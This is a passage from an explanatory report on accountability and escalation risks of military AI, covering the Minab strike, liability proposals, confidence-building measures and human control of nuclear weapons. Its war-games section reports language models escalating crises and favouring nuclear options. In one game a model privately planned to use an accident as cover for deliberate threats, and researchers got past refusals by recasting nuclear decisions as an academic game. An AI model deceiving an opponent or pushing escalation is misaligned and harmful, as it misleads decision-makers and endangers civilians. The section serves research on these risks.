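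Command responsibility is poorly suited to accidents because it depends on a crime by subordinates, and a drone cannot commit one. A general who ignores reports that a system keeps misidentifying buses may be reckless, but that would be the general's own crime rather than command responsibility for someone else's.

Military discipline sets a lower bar. Article 92 of the American military code punishes dereliction of duty, including through negligence, and Just Security considers it the most realistic basis for a prosecution over Minab. It applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update a database. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members and concluded that no war crime had occurred.

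A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. If its armed forces breach IHL, it owes full reparation, which can include compensation, restitution and an acknowledgement of the wrong. But families generally cannot claim this in an international court, and one country's courts will rarely hear a case against another country's armed forces.

### Whether a responsibility gap exists

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could have predicted. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the weapon. Governments have responded mainly by declaring that people remain responsible. All seven texts in Liivoja's comparison mention responsibility or accountability. In the CCW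 draft of December 2025, states agreed that neither could be "transferred to machines", but this wording does not identify which person is responsible.

In case A, a sensor fault sends a drone's weapon into a house. If the army had tested and maintained the drone properly, and nobody knew of the fault, its soldiers made an honest and reasonable mistake. No crime occurred, and the state probably owes the family nothing under international law. This is a gap from the family's point of view, but it predates AI, since a defective artillery shell can produce the same result.

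Case B, in which a drone tested in a desert attacks a bus in a snow-covered town, is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Nobody predicted that the drone would mistake the bus for a target, but somebody chose to send it into conditions in which it had not been tested. If the commander knew about the lack of testing, the decision was at least careless, and the state would struggle to show that it took feasible precautions.

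If instead the testers knew the drone's limits but nobody told the commander, a criminal prosecution would probably fail, because no one person had both the knowledge and the power to decide. The state would have a weaker defence, because the testers and the commander are both its agents. Lawyers could still argue over whether the testers' knowledge made the commander's mistake unreasonable.

Something like this seems to have happened before Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

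Case C has the smallest responsibility gap, because an officer looked at the program's label and ordered the strike. If there was time to check, the officer breached the duty to verify. Automation bias may explain the error but is a weak excuse, at least for an officer whose training warned about it. Superiors deserve much of the blame if they allowed only 30 seconds for each target or taught officers to trust the screen, as the Army had taught the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

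Criminal law has a gap, which AI widens by dividing knowledge among more people, and compensation has another where nobody was at fault. State responsibility covers many of the cases in between, where someone was at fault but no one is criminally liable, at least in principle.

### Proposals to pay without proving fault

Strict liability would close the compensation gap for a chosen class of weapons. If it covered autonomous weapons, a state that used one would have to pay for the civilian harm it caused, even if no one had broken a rule. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects is a precedent. It makes a state that launches a satellite absolutely liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground if it falls. Supporters argue that a state benefits from the weapon, knows more about it than its victims do, and would test it more thoroughly if it had to pay for failures.

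The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has developed the idea furthest. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof proposed "war torts", modelled on domestic tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause without convicting them of a crime. *War Torts* (2022) extended the proposal to all weapons and to lawful as well as unlawful attacks. A state would then pay compensation for the house in case A and for the two foreseen deaths in case D, the lawful strike on an ammunition depot.

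Crootof's later, wider proposal addresses one of the better objections to strict liability for autonomous weapons alone. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills one civilian per 100 strikes and an older, manually guided weapon kills two. If the state had to pay only for deaths caused by the autonomous weapon, it would save money by using the manually guided one, which kills more people. Under the wider proposal, it would pay for deaths caused by either weapon and so have a reason to prefer the safer one.

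Other objections apply to both versions. Payment might come to look like the price of a licence to kill civilians. Crootof replies that domestic tort and criminal law coexist, and a driver who pays damages can still go to prison. Governments could also find the cost unpredictable, and it is often hard to establish after a battle which side's weapon destroyed a building. The more serious obstacle is political, because states that would not accept the word "predictable" in a CCW report seem unlikely to accept open-ended financial liability.

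States can instead pay victims' families voluntarily without admitting fault, which lawyers call an *ex gratia* payment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Such payments do not require a trial, but the government decides who gets them and how much, and need not publish what went wrong. Suing suppliers is also difficult. An American court dismissed a case that relatives of some of the victims brought against the government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air-defence system.

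### Reporting and investigating

Compensation and punishment both depend on finding out what happened. Under the last clause of the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after incidents with autonomous weapons that may involve violations of IHL. Most of the draft's practical measures used the weaker word "should".

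By September 2026 the clause was paragraph 47 of the draft report. According to the United Nations transcript, Mozambique supported it but wanted each state to decide how to carry it out, and Peru could accept dropping the word "internal". Ukraine regarded the duty as customary law and outside any state's exclusive internal jurisdiction. The clause probably survived in some form, because it is not on any of the published lists of what American and Russian diplomats removed on the last day.

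Even in its December form, the clause had large gaps. It covered only autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied to Minab. It also covered only incidents that might break the law, so it could exclude an honest and reasonable mistake like the one in case A, even though somebody would have to investigate to know that the mistake was reasonable. Its "internal" mechanisms would leave an army to investigate itself, and Hathaway and Khan show why that matters.

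Khan, a journalist, sued the Pentagon to obtain more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Most of the assessments began with a report from Airwars, a non-governmental group, rather than from the forces that carried out the strikes. A study of the assessments found that investigators relied too much on inadequate video, worked from incomplete strike logs and sometimes left units to examine their own actions. It concludes that prosecuting individuals will not stop errors produced by faulty systems, and that the law should stress the state's duty to correct those systems. The study does not address legal responsibility for AI, but its argument applies well there, since a software fault recurs until somebody corrects it.

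The US Law of War Manual and an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff already require American forces to report and investigate incidents that may violate the law of war, whether or not AI is involved. Because these rules apply only to possible violations, they would not cover a case in which a program recommended striking a school and an analyst caught the error in time. Engineers would learn a great deal from such near misses.

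Britain's trigger for reporting is broader, because JSP 936's rule on withdrawing systems that behave in unintended ways means someone has to alert managers even if nobody was hurt. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to publish a register of accidents involving military AI.

| Step | What the principles and drafts contain | What armed forces require or do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | REAIM's 2026 text recommends it; the CCW draft makes it a duty for autonomous weapons | The US requires it for possible violations; Britain requires a review of systems that misbehave |
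| Investigation | The CCW draft calls for effective internal mechanisms | The US investigates itself, sometimes under an officer from outside the chain of command |
| Correction | Measure J and its equivalents cover stopping a system, and measure I covers monitoring | Britain halts use until managers have reviewed the system; the US reviews substantial changes to autonomous weapons |
| Payment | None of the main texts deals with it | States may pay voluntarily, without admitting fault |

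Investigating an accident and assigning responsibility for it depend on records. The American and NATO principles include traceability, and the Political Declaration calls for systems that auditors can examine. The proposal at the CCW talks for operational logs covered only autonomous weapons. For case C, a useful log would show what the program displayed, how old its data was and how long the officer looked at the display.

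### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

For a few years the United States had an organisation that could have connected investigations to prevention. The Biden administration built it up after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed it was attacking an Islamic State operative in a car carrying explosives, but the driver, who was killed, was an aid worker with an American charity. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration's 2022 strategy called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

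Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. At Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine, although they were not mandatory.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the preceding year. The officials involved in the Minab investigation were less certain that a review would have raised doubts about that building. But a check that includes mapping nearby civilians seems well suited to finding a school with a painted football pitch.

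In July 2026 members of Congress accused Hegseth of having "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians and warned that the administration might be breaking the law, according to *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026). The Pentagon still counts some civilian deaths. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but that figure leaves out its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026). In October 2026 Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm with technical experts and some allies.

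### What investigators have established about Minab

An early American inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible. According to Lawfare, a legal news site, the Pentagon then opened a fuller inquiry under a general from outside the chain of command, and an unnamed official told NPR that the general's task was to find out "not if this happened, but how". In March 2026 Rona wrote that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but in September Bloomberg reported that the United States had not yet accepted it publicly. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

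Investigators told Bloomberg about an accumulation of errors: an old classification, a rushed schedule, cuts to the civilian protection teams and too much reliance on AI. Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff find and assess targets. Maven held the outdated classification of the Minab site and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why.

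This is evidence that people misused or misunderstood an AI system, rather than that the system made a mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school, and Central Command says people keep the final decision. In March, officials had thought AI was an unlikely cause, and Bo, citing the New York Times, considered human error the key factor. Palantir denies that there is evidence of a fault in its software and says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

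Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies. It is a useful correction, and suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, though it might not have found the school.

Nobody has shown that the strike would have been avoided without Maven. The error was in the database, and an old map led to the destruction of an embassy in 1999, long before Maven existed. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it. By speeding up decisions, AI can raise the number of accidents without making any single target less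 reliable. If one database entry in 500 is wrong and nobody checks, a staff that approves 100 targets should expect 0.2 mistaken strikes, and a staff that approves 1,000 should expect two.

Legal opinion on individual guilt is divided. Just Security doubts that the strike meets the International Criminal Court's standard of intent, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known about the school. Bo thinks the failures were so obvious that the planners would struggle to deny that they at least accepted the risk. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that "the US" had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

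That conclusion attributes awareness to a state, but a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was aware. The 2019 analyst's note shows that somebody in the American government knew about changes at the site, but not that anyone who approved the strike knew. The mission's standard of proof is also lower than a criminal court's. A trial is unlikely in any case, because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. The mission's finding better supports a case for state responsibility, for which an unreasonable failure to verify is enough.

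The mission also judged that an attack on a sports centre in Lamerd, which killed or injured 22 civilians, was an American war crime. Central Command denies striking the city that day. No published finding appears to link AI to that attack or to civilian deaths from Israeli strikes in the campaign.

The Pentagon's report could answer some open questions, including what Maven displayed and who looked at it. Members of Congress demanded its release in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Officials say the work has been nearly complete for months. But in mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, in The Straits Times.

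The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft would also force the release of reports on civilian harm. The House deadline is weak because it starts only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete, and in October the Pentagon still described it as ongoing.

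## Accidents that could start or widen a war

An accident between two armed forces can kill people elsewhere, days later, if the other state mistakes it for a deliberate attack and strikes back. Most published principles barely mention this harm. The Pentagon dropped the word "escalatory" from its draft, and neither NATO nor the states behind the Political Declaration restored it. States' 2024 draft resolution on military AI did list miscalculation and escalation among the risks, the United Nations reported, but it only encouraged governments to pursue efforts to address them.

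### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in scale or kind, such as when one side attacks a new type of target or uses a more destructive weapon. Leaders often escalate on purpose. Accidental escalation results from an action that nobody in charge intended, such as a launch by a faulty system. Inadvertent escalation results from an action that leaders ordered without expecting the other side to see it as a serious step. For example, a government might send drones on what it considers a routine patrol, and its neighbour might see them as the start of an invasion.

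Better sensors and more testing make a faulty launch less likely, but they don't stop a neighbour from misreading a patrol that goes exactly as planned. To prevent that, neighbours would have to know what each regards as routine.

Case F, in which the automated defences of two states react to each other's movements and exchange fire, involves both inadvertent and accidental escalation. Suppose the defences belong to two warships near a disputed island. Both captains sailed there on orders, but neither government expected the other to treat its ship's movements as an attack, so the crisis begins inadvertently. The shots are accidental because nobody in either government decided to open fire.

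### From the first shot to a war

Case F leads to war only if the machines fire, a government interprets the firing as an attack and responds with force, and both governments then miss the chance to correct the mistake.

There is plenty of evidence that automated defences fire at the wrong targets, as Patriot did in 2003. But there appears to be no public record of two states' automated systems fighting each other, so the evidence for that part of case F comes from other fields. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites financial markets and a book about flies whose price on Amazon, set by simple programs, reached more than $23 million.

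Such a spiral could develop between the two ships even if one ship's system always fired fewer shots than it received. Suppose the first ship's system fires three shots for every two it detects, and the second ship's fires four for every five. Each full exchange then multiplies the first ship's fire by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If the first ship opens with ten shots, it will be firing about 62 after ten exchanges, which take less than two minutes at ten seconds each. If the first system instead answered one shot with one, the multiplier would be 0.8 and the firing would die out. Each navy can test its own rule, but whether the firing grows depends on the two rules together.

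A human crew might notice that something was wrong and stop. CNAS observes that people can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas a machine follows its programming even when the rules no longer make sense.

Crews under time pressure have misread what they saw. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter. Governments usually have more time and information, but even a calm government may draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of an accidental burst of fire is one in 1,000 and the chance of a deliberate attack is one in 10,000. A navy that comes under fire should then think an accident ten times as likely as an attack. In a crisis, with many ships close together, the chances might be one in 500 for an accident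 and one in 50 for an attack. An attack is then ten times as likely as an accident, so a careful staff would mistake a real accident for an attack.

The evidence that a government would go to war over such an incident is much weaker. Neither the destruction of the Iranian airliner in 1988 nor that of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 led the injured state to declare war, though both killed people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected 150 deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That supports one argument for uncrewed systems, that a government can more easily tolerate losing them.

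These cases are somewhat reassuring, but people made the decisions and had hours or days to do so. The historical record is also short and may reflect luck. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) makes this point about nuclear crises, since historians can study only those that ended without nuclear war. Case F seems unlikely to start a war between states that are otherwise at peace. It is more worrying in a crisis when both states already expect to fight, or in a limited war that an extra hundred deaths could widen.

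Governments can also lose the chance to correct a mistake, as has happened when communications were slow. CNAS gives the example of the Battle of New Orleans, which armies fought after negotiators had signed the treaty ending the War of 1812. If autonomous drones operate without a radio link, their government might agree to a ceasefire and be unable to recall them, and the other side might take the next attack as proof of bad faith. This could happen because of how such drones work, but how often it would wreck a truce is conjecture.

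The American government has argued that AI could help leaders avoid unintended escalation by giving them better and faster information, according to a fact sheet quoted in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). This is plausible for a minister deciding whether to retaliate, but the information would help the two ships only if their systems held fire long enough for somebody to use it.

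### War games with language models

A language model, an AI that generates text, would probably not control the ships' weapons in case F, but staff might use one an hour later to draft options for a minister. Several groups have tested what such models recommend in a crisis.

Rivera and colleagues carried out the best-known early experiment on escalation by language models in 2024. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they tested five commercially available models. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played eight countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. Each game started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over a whole game, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the sudden jumps in escalation.

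Payne's experiment is more useful for studying accidents because he built them into the game. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told that the change was accidental.

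Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes, and the simulation raised both to all-out war. The experiment shows that when a leader chooses an extreme but limited action, a single accident can be enough to cause all-out war. It does not measure how often real accidents would do this, because the rule could only make an action more aggressive.

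The models also tried to exploit their own accidents. One wrote in a private note that an accidental escalation might give cover for deliberate nuclear threats, because the opponent did not know it was an accident. Real governments may be similarly tempted. A navy whose system has misfired might prefer to look bold rather than incompetent, which would give it a reason not to use a hotline.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from minor ones to surrender. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2's typical peak on the 1,000-point scale was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the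 effect of the deadlines.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models with shorter questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

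The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Google's Gemini chose an actual nuclear attack most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, although it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model. Seven of the eight models made the most nuclear choices when advising North Korea. Adding sentences that mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate for three models.

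The most important finding for a military staff may be that the answers were unstable. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once could therefore give the minister an answer that came about by chance.

Some AI models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) by Jensen and colleagues. Nine models advised one of two invented countries competing for a resource, and only the country they advised had nuclear weapons. Each model made a single decision after an identical history, and the researchers changed only the language of the question. Because several models had refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

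This workaround points to a weakness of all these experiments, since a model may recommend one thing in a game and another to a real command staff. Payne's states were fictional, and Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses the models. The scenarios also have no correct answers, so a rate of 23 per cent is not necessarily too high. Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier American–Chinese war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

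The experiments suggest that a military staff should not rely on a single answer from a model, and that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. They provide no estimate of how likely a real war is. The danger to real command depends on whether officials would follow bad advice. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some would, although a cabinet discussing war has more advisers and more time than the participants had.

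### Measures to prevent a misreading

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that states take to reduce the risk of misreading one another. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by warships and provided for regular consultation. The two governments remained rivals, but they shared an interest in not fighting by mistake.

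Horowitz and Scharre considered how to adapt such measures to military AI. They offered them as ideas for study, without endorsing any in particular.

| Measure | What it would do in case F | Why a state might refuse | Adoption by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | Set rules for when the systems may fire | Waiting may mean taking the first hit | Apparently none |
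| Markings that show a system's autonomy | Warn the other crew that a machine may have fired | Markings can reveal weaknesses, and an enemy can fake them | Apparently none |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Keep the two systems out of each other's range | Staying away may look like giving up a territorial claim | Apparently none for autonomous systems |
| Hotlines and military talks | Let governments explain the firing before they retaliate | Distrust, or reluctance to admit a mistake | Several exist, and the US and China are building one for AI |
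| Shared test standards | Possibly limit how strongly a system answers fire | Better tests also improve an enemy's weapons | NATO promises certification among allies; rivals appear to have none |

An incidents agreement would address case F most directly. In one version, every state would declare that its autonomous systems fire only if fired on first. If both ships followed this rule, neither would fire because of the other's movements. But a malfunction could still cause a first shot, and the other ship could return fire under the rule. In the two-ship example, the firing would then grow by a fifth with each exchange. The agreement would also need to limit replies, for instance to one shot for each shot received.

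Other states could check whether a navy was following such rules. They cannot read the software of a foreign ship from outside, but nearby ships can see whether it opens fire or comes too close. It is less certain that a state would keep the rules when they put it at a military disadvantage. Before the First World War, maritime law regulated attacks on merchant ships, but submarines could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves, and the belligerents abandoned the rules. A navy that expects a salvo of fast missiles might likewise decide that letting the enemy shoot first is too dangerous.

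The agreements that the United States and China made in 1998 and 2014 have not prevented naval and air incidents, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. Some Chinese officers have been interested in going further. In February 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

Markings work only if everyone understands them the same way. A ship may have several modes, and its own crew may misunderstand which one it is in, just as an officer misunderstood the mode of a Patriot system in 2003 when ordering its launchers to ready. If a foreign crew trusted a light that meant "under human control" and then came under automatic fire, it would be more likely to think the attack deliberate.

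Closed areas would work well in case F because the ships would never meet, but governments would find them hardest to agree on around disputed islands, where the risk is greatest. The India–China border is an example of what partial rules can achieve. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 did not prevent the fighting there in 2020, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

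Before agreeing to shared test standards, a government has to decide whether it would rather face an enemy with reliable weapons or accident-prone ones. An accident-prone enemy may be easier to beat in a war, but its accidents could harm the government during a tense peace. Even good standards would not cover the interaction in case F unless the two navies exercised together or exchanged simulators, which rivals are unlikely to do.

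### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made the most progress on communication. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel was still being built. Each country would use it to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

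It is unclear whether the exchange of fire in case F would count as such an incident, because the channel seems to be for advanced AI models and a ship's defences may run on simple rules. The two countries' work on crisis communication fits the case better. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on the subject in Washington on 2–3 November, after China announced that the governments would finish preparing a memorandum on it. The American side gave no details of any specific agreements, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

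A hotline also helps only if somebody answers it. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore it, but they used it little afterwards. CNAS had warned that such contacts are hardest to maintain when states most need them. In case F, a separate, low-level line between the two fleets might work better than one between capitals, because closing it would send a weaker political signal.

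War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the plans include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of power. This makes them easier to accept but leaves each government to decide which accidents to report.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

An accident in case F would be far more dangerous if the ships belonged to nuclear-armed states and one of them began to doubt that its nuclear forces would survive. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The published texts differ in how much they would keep under human control.

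| Text | What people should control | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 version | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | American proposal |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | No nuclear clause | Roughly 60 states |
| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems, including those with AI | 118 states, with 9 against and 44 abstaining |
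| US–Chinese understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions", not only nuclear ones | Presidents Trump and Xi, by the American account |
| Declaration by parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning | 75 states, none of them nuclear-armed |

The difference between controlling the decision and controlling the system matters for accidents. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. If an AI program had instead judged the warning genuine and sent it straight to the Soviet leader, who then ordered a launch, a person would still have made the decision, and the 2024 statement would have been satisfied. The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration also covered the actions that inform the decision.

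CNAS notes that machine learning usually needs many examples, and there are none of a nuclear attack on a modern state. Engineers would have to use simulations to train a program to detect one, and its failures might appear only when real sensors produced something the simulations had left out.

The states that endorsed the final Political Declaration may still apply its general measures to nuclear systems. Measure C calls for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications". Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, add that safeguards should be stricter when the potential consequences are more serious. But their commentary does not discuss nuclear weapons or explain why the final version omits the clause.

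Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the General Assembly's resolution, according to the United Nations: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of the six have promised human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The six may have opposed the resolution because it covered whole systems, which would affect how they modernise warning and communications, and because they did not want other states to set the terms.

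One argument for automation is that it could give leaders less reason to launch in a hurry on an uncertain warning. A government may fear that an enemy's first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a response, but they have less need to rush if they trust a system to retaliate after their deaths. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic system for this purpose, called Perimeter and sometimes known as a "dead hand". The argument has some force, but the machine itself could then produce a false alarm, with no officer like Petrov to catch it.

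CNAS also suggested that nuclear states could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other vehicles designed to return. No state was known to have deployed such a vehicle with nuclear weapons in 2021, so the promise would have been easy to make, but Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. No such agreement appears to exist. CNAS thought that cheating on a pledge of human control would do fairly little harm to the other parties, since states would probably sign only if they already kept humans in control. For the same reason, a pledge might not change much.

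The November 2026 understanding is broader and vaguer than the 2024 one. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. A ship's defensive shot in case F would hardly be a "major" action, so the machines could start the exchange without breaking the agreement.

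Wider diplomacy has done less. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus. On 4 December the parties to the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference.
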